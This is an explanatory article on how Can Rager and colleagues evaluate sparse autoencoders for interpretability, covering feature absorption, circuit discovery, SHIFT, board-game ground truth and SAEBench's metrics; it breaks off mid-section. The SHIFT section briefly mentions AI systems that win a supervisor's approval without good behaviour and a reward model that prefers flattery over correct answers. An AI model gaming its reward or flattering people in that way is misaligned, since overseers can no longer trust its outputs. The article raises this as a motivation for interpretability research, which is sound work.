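# Can Rager on how to evaluate sparse autoencoders

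## Sparse autoencoders, their usual scores, and Rager's objection

Can Rager researches interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes internally. Much of his work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that split those numbers into parts people may be able to understand. With Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks, Neel Nanda and others, he has argued that researchers should judge an SAE by what it lets them do, such as tracing the cause of a behaviour or removing an unwanted concept, as well as by how sparsely and accurately it rebuilds the original numbers.

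Rager is a physics graduate who, according to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, moved into language models through ARENA and AI Safety Camp, two programmes for newcomers to AI safety. His early papers were about circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that together produce a given behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that a fast linear approximation recovered circuits better than the slower methods then in use. A $25,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, supported a project on finding circuits among SAE units. That project became *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks, Rager and colleagues. At MATS in the summer of 2024, Rager and Karvonen started SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs.

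### Activations, latents and dictionaries

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that recurs throughout this work, an activation has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely has a clear meaning, since it may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more concepts than there are entries by letting the directions overlap a little. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

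Dictionary learning is a general method for recovering such ingredients. It describes every data point as a weighted sum of a few elements from a long list, the dictionary, and it learns both the list and the weights from the data. The method came into interpretability from neuroscience, where researchers in the 1990s used it to model how brains represent images. An SAE is one form of it. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of strengths $h$, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

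$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Each entry of $h$ belongs to one latent, a single unit of the SAE. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The matrix $W_D$ has one column per latent, and that column is the latent's direction. There are far more latents than entries in the activation: the SAEs in SAEBench have between about 4,000 and 65,000. Training adjusts the weights ($W_E$ and $W_D$) and the biases ($b_E$ and $b_D$) to make the following loss small:

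$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents, so every active latent increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets by how much. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, so a person or another language model has to work out afterwards what a latent stands for, usually by reading the passages on which it is strongest.

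The reconstruction is never exact. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a very small research model, the error accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations. They kept this error as a separate term in their circuits to show how much of a behaviour the latents did not explain.

### L0 and loss recovered

Two scores have dominated the comparison of SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower number means a sparser description. SAEs in common use have an L0 of roughly 20 to 200. Loss recovered measures fidelity. A researcher runs the language model, swaps the true activation for the SAE's reconstruction, and checks how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

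$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when the researcher sets the activation to zero. If the three values are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is (2.4 − 10.0) / (2.0 − 10.0), or 0.95. That seems nearly perfect, although the reconstruction has raised the model's loss by a fifth. The score also depends on how much zeroing the activation raises the loss. If $H_0$ were 6.0 and the other two values stayed the same, the same SAE would score 0.90.

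Researchers usually train several SAEs of one design at different sparsities and plot loss recovered, or squared error, against L0. This curve is called the sparsity-fidelity frontier, and a new design counts as an improvement if it reconstructs better at the same L0. In a December 2024 Bluesky thread, Can Rager counted more than ten new SAE approaches in a year.

These scores are proxy metrics, meaning that each stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly. Researchers want latents that match the concepts the model uses, but nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check an SAE against. The training loss also relies on a proxy. L0 is a count, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and an L1 penalty is used instead. This penalty makes latent activations weaker than the best reconstruction would need.

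### How a good score can mislead

Karvonen and colleagues point out in the SAEBench paper that an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a separate latent for every activation the model produces. Such an SAE would be a lookup table. It would top any sparsity-fidelity plot, but a person reading it would learn nothing about what "Canada" has in common with "France". Real SAEs drift some way in this direction as they grow, with a single latent for mathematics giving way to separate ones for algebra and geometry.

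A more practical problem is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with one latent for "short" and one for "starts with S" should activate both on that word. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, have length one, and are each present at strength one. Two active latents then add 2 to the L1 penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions, at a strength of about 1.41, reproduces the same activation and adds only 1.41. Training therefore favours an SAE in which the "short" latent also carries the S information and the "starts with S" latent stays off for that one word. This lowers L0 without harming reconstruction, but the "starts with S" latent no longer detects every word that starts with S.

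Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one could occur only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair and left the other two unaffected. They then found absorption in an SAE on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words starting with S, yet it is off for the token "short", where latent 1085 comes on instead. Latent 1085 points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does, but it comes on about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the information. Setting latent 1085 to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent, and that effect vanished once the researchers removed the S component from its direction. This is good causal evidence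 for one case. They also report absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested, though always on the same spelling task.

Someone who reads latent 6510's strongest examples would see S-words and conclude that it tracks S-words. This mistake is harmless for spelling, but it would matter a good deal for a latent that a safety team relied on to detect deception. Neither L0 nor loss recovered would reveal the mistake.

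Later work has strengthened the objection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated activations from 50 known features, with 11 active at a time on average, and compared two SAEs limited to an L0 of 5. They built one by hand from the correct directions and trained the other in the normal way. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one. When too few latents can be active, a latent that mixes in parts of related features reconstructs more of the activation than one that represents a single feature. A researcher relying on a sparsity-fidelity plot would therefore reject the correct SAE. The result depends on L0 being below its true value, which nobody knows for a language model, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think most SAEs in use do have too low an L0. The simulated data also follow the same assumption about directions that SAEs rely on.

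*Priors in Time*, a later paper by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), argues that the usual training loss treats each token as independent of the tokens before it, whereas a model's activations depend heavily on context. The paper's alternative method first predicts what it can of an activation from the preceding text, then describes the remainder sparsely. On web text its reconstruction error was 0.139, the same as that of the best standard SAE. The two methods differed more in how well they captured the slowly changing part of the activations, which carries information such as the current event in a story. The output of standard SAEs had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.37 with this slow part, compared with 0.75 for the output of the new method's predictive part. In a post about the paper, Rager asked whether SAEs recover such slow concepts and answered "Not really." The comparison somewhat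 favors the new method, because its predictive part was designed to pick up context, but it still shows two methods with the same reconstruction error capturing quite different things.

### The position and how its wording changed

The idea began as an aside in work on circuits by Marks and colleagues, with Rager as second author. They noticed that the error terms accounted for less of a behaviour when the SAEs seemed better on inspection, and remarked that circuit discovery "could be adapted into a measure of SAE quality".

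In July 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues addressed the question directly in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They evaluated SAEs on models of chess and Othello, where the board position provides a ground truth. According to the contribution statement, Rager helped design the new scores and choose the board properties, and maintained the basic dictionary-learning code with Marks. The paper is less critical of the old scores than its successors are. The new scores were highest at the bend of the sparsity-fidelity frontier, where researchers already believed the best SAEs lay, and the team took this as support for that belief. They also acknowledged that they had not tested whether the latents were useful in later interpretability work.

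Four months later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with Karvonen and Rager as equal first authors. They described sparsity and fidelity as unsupervised proxies that do not always go with interpretability. They proposed "directly measuring SAEs through their applicability to downstream tasks", meaning tasks that someone uses the SAE for after training it. Their own tests used the removal of concepts from a classifier, and they asked readers to treat the scores only as additional evidence within a broader set.

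The broader set arrived in December 2024 with the first release of SAEBench. In the accompanying post, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) called performance on downstream tasks "a robust signal of usefulness". In his Bluesky thread, Rager wrote that the field had relied on "imperfect proxy metrics". He said it had adopted newer designs such as JumpReLU and TopK because they did better on those metrics, but the new tests showed that these designs had made feature absorption worse. He added that the newer designs still beat the older ReLU type on most measures and that the field was making real progress.

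Rager's most striking example, the one about absorption, no longer holds. In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues reported that their ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of all once they had improved the training. They now think the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, which never turn on. The newer designs' better proxy scores therefore had not come with more absorption. Rager's general argument does not depend on this example, but the episode shows that a more meaningful test can also mislead when the SAEs being tested have a defect.

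The SAEBench paper of March 2025 states the position most carefully. Karvonen and Rager led the project together, designed the suite with Nanda and Marks, and wrote most of the first draft. The paper recommends judging SAEs by "properties that practitioners actually care about", where the same sentence had previously recommended downstream tasks. It doesn't explain why it widened the standard, but a likely reason is that some of the eight scores, including the one for absorption, detect faults and don't measure performance on tasks that anyone needs done. Karvonen and colleagues also assess the old scores, calling the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient". The suite still includes reconstruction as one of four capabilities, alongside concept detection, interpretability and the separation of independent concepts.

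Reconstruction is worth keeping as a measure because it covers the whole SAE and needs no labels. Tests of named concepts need labelled data, so they reach only the small share of latents related to gender, professions, first letters and the like. It is less clear how to read "necessary". An SAE that loses most of what the model computes cannot explain the model, but the paper sets no minimum score, and in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulation the correct SAE reconstructed worse than a wrong one. It seems safest to require a minimum reconstruction score and put little weight on small differences above it.

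Rager and his co-authors also chose not to merge the eight scores into one. The scores differ in scale and noise, and some researchers care more about readable latents while others care more about faithful reconstruction, so any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs. As a result, researchers cannot use SAEBench to determine which of two SAEs is better overall.

Evaluations that move beyond the sparsity-fidelity curve can still rely on proxies. For example, success at removing gender from a classifier of professions is a proxy for usefulness on problems that nobody has tried yet. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) treats SAEBench's scores as proxy metrics and checks whether each one tracks the ground truth where there is one, rises during training, and stays the same when rerun.

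## Early tests: circuits, a biased classifier and board positions

Before SAEBench, Rager and his co-authors tested SAEs on three problems. *Sparse Feature Circuits* used them to explain how a model chooses a verb form and to remove a gender cue from a classifier. The third test used chess and Othello models.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

After "The athlete that the managers like", a model has to prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete", not "managers". Marks and colleagues looked for the latents behind such choices in Pythia-70M. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They tracked $m$, the gap between the log probabilities the model gives the two verb forms ("are" minus "is" in this case).

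Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Marks and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They trained one more on the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before the first layer. They then treated each latent at each token position, and each SAE's reconstruction error, as a node in the model's computation.

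The direct way to measure a latent's importance is to run the model on "The teacher", force the latent to the strength it has on "The teachers", and record the change in $m$. This change is the latent's indirect effect. With tens of thousands of latents per SAE, running the model once for each would take far too long, so the team estimated the effect from the gradient, the rate at which $m$ changes with the latent's strength $a$:

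$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a latent has strength 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and the gradient is −0.4. The estimated effect is −0.4 × (0 − 3), or 1.2, so switching the latent off should push the model towards "are". This approximation is called attribution patching, and Rager had studied it with Syed and Conmy. One backward pass through the model computes the gradients for all the latents. The method assumes that $m$ changes linearly with a latent's strength, and it underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which is slower but more accurate, averaging the gradient over ten points between the two strengths.

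To build the circuit, they averaged each node's estimated effect over all the sentence pairs and kept the node if the absolute value of that average exceeded a chosen threshold. They selected the links between nodes the same way. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Two scores describe how good a circuit is. For faithfulness, the researcher sets every node outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset and checks how much of the behaviour survives:

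$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the value with only the circuit $C$ working normally, $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Completeness applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. Its ideal value is 0, since any behaviour that survives without the circuit must come from parts the search missed.

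Marks and colleagues found that about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on held-out sentences, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits built from neurons by the same procedure needed about 1,500 neurons for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to explain half. Raters recruited from the ARENA Slack channel also found the latents easier to interpret, scoring those in an agreement circuit at 62 out of 100 for interpretability, against 30 for neurons.

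These node counts make SAEs look better than they should, because some of the nodes are reconstruction errors. Each error node is an entire vector, which can hold as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and also report results without the error nodes. Removing the errors in the residual stream badly disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. The circuits that people can read are also far from complete. For sentences with a relative clause, the team raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia, few enough to label by hand, but the resulting circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. Its labels do suggest a sensible mechanism, in which some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the end of the clause to latents that promote the matching verb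 form.

A more serious challenge concerns the choice of neurons. Marks and colleagues defined neurons as single entries in a block's output vectors. An MLP block also has a larger set of internal units, each of which passes through its own nonlinear function before the block mixes them into its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these internal units as the neurons and repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger open model. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. They closed the remaining gap by replacing integrated gradients with RelP, which computes gradients as if the model's nonlinear steps were linear around the given input. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

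SAEs therefore don't seem necessary for compact circuits, at least on this task, though they may still make circuits easier to read. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they didn't repeat the human ratings. They could still interpret some neurons. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group among those 23 made the model name the capitals of other states.

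### Removing a gender cue with SHIFT

Circuits of latents are more useful if someone can act on them, and SHIFT was the first attempt by Marks, Rager and their co-authors to do so. It addresses classifiers that rely on the wrong cue when the training data cannot separate it from the right one. They were motivated by a worry about AI systems trained on human feedback, where good behaviour and behaviour that merely wins a supervisor's approval may earn the same rewards. More data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two, but examining the model's internals might.

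To imitate this situation, Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled with profession and gender. For training, they kept only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all tokens in a biography. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

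The team then computed a circuit of 67 latents for the probe's decisions by estimating the effect of setting each latent to zero. For each latent in the circuit, they read the passages of ordinary text where it was most active and looked at the tokens whose probability it affected most. They judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased biographies with those latents still set to zero.

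| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, that the classifier handles worst. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a probe trained on balanced data, without using any balanced labels to correct the classifier.

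Human judgement also compared well with selection using labels. When the team used the balanced set to pick the 55 latents with the most influence on gender, overall accuracy was again 88.5 percent, but accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.9 percent. They could not run SHIFT with neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons meant. Choosing 55 neurons using the balanced labels gave an overall accuracy of only 75.5 percent.

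In their later paper on concept erasure, Karvonen and colleagues reran the experiment with different sets of SAEs. Their biased probe started at 59 percent. Ablating latents in 16 SAEs of the older ReLU type, spread over the embeddings and five layers, raised it to 88 percent. Using a single TopK SAE, a type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, raised it to 90 percent. This is a good sign for the newer design, since one SAE is much easier to train and inspect than 16. But ablating latents in the embedding SAE alone raised the probe to 86 percent, which casts doubt on the whole test. An embedding depends only on its token, not on the surrounding text, so most of the gender cue must lie in individual words such as "she" and "Mr".

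A researcher can remove such a cue without an SAE. After the pronouns and gendered titles are deleted from the biased biographies, an ordinary linear probe trained on layer 1 activations from Pythia-70M reaches 93.7 percent accuracy on the balanced set and 89.2 percent for the worst group. The same method gives 86.5 percent on the balanced set at layer 4, the layer the original probe used. For another language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7 percent after the deletions, so the task hardly needs a language model's computations either.

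Bias in Bios therefore cannot show that SAEs are needed. The critics who ran the deletion experiments do not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and they would raise the same complaint about any dataset this simple. SHIFT also lets a person discover the unwanted cue, whereas someone deleting pronouns must already know that gender is the problem. This advantage is small on Bias in Bios, because a glance at the biographies would reveal the pattern. It would matter more for a cue that depends on context, such as a reward model's preference for flattery over correct answers, which is closer to the problem that motivated SHIFT.

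The experiment became the basis for two automated scores, SCR and TPP, that Rager and Karvonen later included in SAEBench.

### Board positions as ground truth

Neither of these tests shows whether an SAE has found the concepts that the model uses. Board games come closer, because the rules determine the position after any sequence of moves. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess model and more than 500 on an Othello model. Both are small language models with eight layers and activations of 512 entries. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and the Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves, all given only as lists of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Earlier researchers had nonetheless recovered the board from the activations with linear probes, which is good evidence that the models represent it.

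The team wrote a program that checks a board position for about 1,000 properties. For chess, 768 of them concern whether a particular type of piece is on a particular square (12 types on 64 squares). Others concern strategy, such as whether there is a pin or a fork. The team compared the latents with these properties in two ways.

Coverage asks whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its strength exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, which turns it into a yes-or-no detector. Its precision for a property is the share of positions with the latent on in which the property holds. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the latent is on. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only if both are. Coverage takes the best F1 score that any latent $i$ achieves for each property $g$, then averages over the set of properties $G$:

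$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together reveal the position. On 1,000 games, the researchers record which board properties each latent identifies with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 new games, they predict that a piece is on a square whenever any latent with high precision for that property is active, and compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board.

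For example, suppose a latent responds only when a white pawn is on e4 and a white knight is on f3. If its precision for the pawn is 0.98 but its recall is 0.10, because the pawn is often there without the knight, its F1 score is only 0.18. It adds little to coverage, but it helps reconstruct the board because it reliably indicates the pieces on both squares when it is active.

| Best result for piece positions | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
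|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is a control. An SAE on an untrained network scores close to zero in chess, so the higher scores must come from what the trained model has learned. The team also had to exclude pieces still on their starting squares, because early positions are easy to guess from the move number. An SAE on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.52 for chess reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

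Linear probes beat the SAEs on every measure. The probes were trained with labels for each property, so the SAEs' reconstruction score of 0.85 is impressive for a method trained without them. An appendix gives 0.67 for chess reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage, without explaining the difference. Karvonen and colleagues take the gap between probes and SAEs as a sign that SAEs miss some of what the model represents. Part of the gap could also come from the strict rule for reading the board, and they warn that another rule might give quite different results.

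The strategic properties are harder to judge. The best chess SAE had a coverage of 1.00 for check but only 0.33 for pins and 0.38 for forks. Linear probes reached just 0.67 on pins and 0.68 on forks, so the chess model may not represent either as a direction at all, in which case an SAE could hardly be expected to find them.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual scores, L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones did better on the board scores, coverage and reconstruction. This is the most useful result for Rager's larger argument because the board scores showed an improvement that the usual scores did not.

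### What p-annealing changed

The same paper introduced a way of training SAEs, p-annealing, that reduces the weakening of latents under the L1 penalty. The new penalty raises each strength to a power $p$:

$$\lambda \sum_i h_i^{\,p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and as $p$ approaches 0 it approaches a count of the active latents. For two latents with strengths of 4 and 0.25, the L1 penalty is 16 times as large for the stronger one. At $p = 0.2$ the penalties are about 1.32 and 0.76, so shrinking a strong latent lowers the total only a little, while switching a weak one off completely lowers it more.

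Training with a low $p$ from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so Karvonen and colleagues kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps and then gradually lowered it to 0.2, adjusting $\lambda$ to keep the overall pressure towards sparsity about the same.

Standard SAEs trained this way did better than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, on the old scores and on coverage. They roughly matched Gated SAEs, which compute which latents are active separately from how strong they are and require 50 percent more computation each time they run. Comparisons of the two methods sometimes differed between the old and new scores. On the chess model, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than the annealed SAEs, but no corresponding lead in coverage.

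### Why language needs a different answer

The board scores require a list of properties, a program that can check each one on any input, and some reason to think the model represents them. In chess, the rules provide the first two and linear probes provide the third. Ordinary text has no such list, and no program can judge whether a passage is ironic as reliably as it can locate a knight. Even in chess, Karvonen and colleagues chose the properties from their own knowledge of the game, so a latent that tracked a real property missing from their list would not count toward the scores.

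*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) deals with the missing ground truth by using a narrow language task that researchers had already analysed in detail. The model, GPT-2 Small, should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe any such sentence: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute, Makelov et al. averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. The resulting vectors form a supervised dictionary, a set of directions whose meanings are known from the start.

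The overall average plus three of these vectors approximates an activation well. To change "Mary" to another name inside the model, a researcher subtracts one vector and adds another. More than 80 percent of the time, these edits led to the same prediction as swapping in the true activation from a sentence with the other name. SAEs can be judged against this standard by how well their reconstructions support the task, how few latents someone must change to make the same edit, and whether the latents match the attributes.

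In early 2024, the SAEs trained on the task's own sentences had many interpretable latents, but editing with them was less successful than editing with the supervised dictionary, even when it changed more latents. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and did no better than SAEs trained on the task's sentences with their directions fixed at random. However, Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly. In the ICLR 2025 version of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, two better designs, Gated and TopK SAEs, are competitive with the supervised dictionary in separating the attributes and controlling the model.

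Because the researchers knew the attributes, they could also see a fault that would otherwise be hard to see. In one part of GPT-2 Small that uses both names, the SAEs learned latents for many values of the name that occurs once but few for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When the researchers shrank the vectors for the name that occurs once, more latents for the repeated name appeared. A concept can matter to the model's answer and still be missing from the SAE because another concept in the same activation has a slightly longer vector.

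Karvonen and colleagues judged in their board-game paper that this approach would not scale, because building the supervised dictionary requires a detailed understanding of the model's computation. Researchers have that understanding for very few behaviours, and they hope to use SAEs mainly on the others.

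## SAEBench, its concept-removal scores, and how reliable they are

Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to remove a gender cue from a classifier. SHIFT needs only texts labelled for the classifier's own task and a person to read the latents, not a full list of the model's concepts. Having a person read the latents is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues automated that step in their 2024 paper on concept erasure. They called the resulting score Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR).

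### From SHIFT to SCR

SCR starts with a linear probe trained on a biased set, such as biographies of male professors and female nurses. To find the latents behind a concept $c$, the researchers give each latent $a$ an attribution score:

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d_a$ is the latent's direction and $P$ is the weight vector of a probe. The second factor is the latent's average strength on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. If the dot product is 0.5 and a latent averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.4 on biographies of men, its score is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. A latent that is equally strong on both groups scores zero even if its direction matches the probe's, so the score filters out latents that are active on almost any text.

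In the version closest to SHIFT, the formula picks the latents with the most influence on the biased probe. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then rates how closely each latent relates to each concept, and the researchers ablate only those it rates as unrelated to the classifier's intended task. Its ratings agreed moderately with the researchers' own (Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). A cheaper version, which SAEBench later adopted, drops the language model and picks latents using a second probe trained on the unwanted cue. Scores with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81.

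SCR is easier to run than SHIFT, but it measures something different. Training a probe on gender requires gender labels, and SHIFT was meant for cases where nobody has labels for the unwanted cue. SCR therefore shows whether an SAE isolates a known cue, but gives little evidence about whether a person could discover an unknown one.

The final step sets the top $N$ latents to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of texts:

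$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, and $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. A score of 1 means the ablation raised the biased probe's accuracy to that of the oracle probe, and a negative score means it lowered accuracy. For example, a biased probe on Gemma-2-2B was right about gender 64 percent of the time, and ablating latents in the best SAE raised this to 83 percent. If the oracle probe reached 95 percent, the score would be (0.83 − 0.64) / (0.95 − 0.64), or 0.61.

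This example reverses the original experiment by treating gender as the wanted concept. Unlike the probes on Pythia-70M, those on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, which they identified with 86 percent accuracy for the same pair of jobs. Removing gender would have left little to improve, so Karvonen and colleagues removed profession and measured the gain on gender. This tests equally well whether an SAE separates the two concepts. But few people would want a classifier that identifies gender better by ignoring profession, so the score is less closely tied to the practical task that justified it. The probe's training also matters, since the Gemma probe's accuracy on gender was below 55 percent with a large batch size.

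### TPP: damaging one concept at a time

SCR needs datasets with two attributes that can be made to correlate. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs only one set of classes, such as professions. The researchers train a probe for each class, ablate the latents that contribute most to one class, and measure how much each probe's accuracy drops. If each profession has its own latents, ablating the nurse latents should lower the accuracy of only the nurse probe.

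The accuracies in this table are invented:

| Probe | No ablation | Nurse latents off | Attorney latents off | Dentist latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Attorney | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Dentist | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The probes lose 0.30, 0.24 and 0.24 when their own latents are off, an average of 0.26. The six other losses average 0.03, mainly because the nurse and dentist latents overlap a little. The TPP score is the difference, 0.23. In symbols, with $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the ablation of class $i$'s latents:

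$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The concept-erasure paper and the SAEBench paper both reverse the subtractions inside the brackets, which would make a good SAE's score negative. This must be a mistake, because the accompanying text describes a high score as good.

Karvonen and colleagues proposed sanity-checking scores like these by testing whether they improve as an SAE trains and how they behave across a range of sparsities. In their experiments, which trained SAEs on 200 million tokens, both scores rose on average during training, and SCR reached about 85 percent of its final value in the first tenth of training. The newer TopK and JumpReLU designs beat the older ReLU type on both scores. But without the language-model judge, an untrained SAE did relatively well on TPP, which the team attributed to its density,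 since about 9,000 of its latents were active on each token.

### The eight metrics of SAEBench

SAEBench combines SCR and TPP with six other metrics, in four groups:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a probe detects a labelled concept from a few latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How much of a first-letter concept has moved from its main latents to others |
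| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it is active |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How much predictive performance survives with the SAE's reconstruction in place |
| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact (the country Paris is in) but not another (the language spoken there) |
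| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | How far suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but spares other subjects |
| Feature disentanglement | SCR | How well ablating a few latents removes an unwanted cue |
| Feature disentanglement | TPP | How far ablating one class's latents harms only that class's probe |

RAVEL and unlearning can succeed by changing a few influential latents, even when the concept is spread over many more. SCR and TPP are stricter, because zeroing a few latents removes a concept completely only if those latents hold all of it. Karvonen and colleagues ran both with $N$, the number of latents zeroed, between 5 and 500. They used 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many.

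They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and evaluated these SAEs with the suite. The SAEs covered seven architectures (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka), three widths, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the effect of width

The most notable result concerned Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Karvonen and Nanda are among the co-authors. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires several nested groups, such as the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768, to reconstruct the activation on their own:

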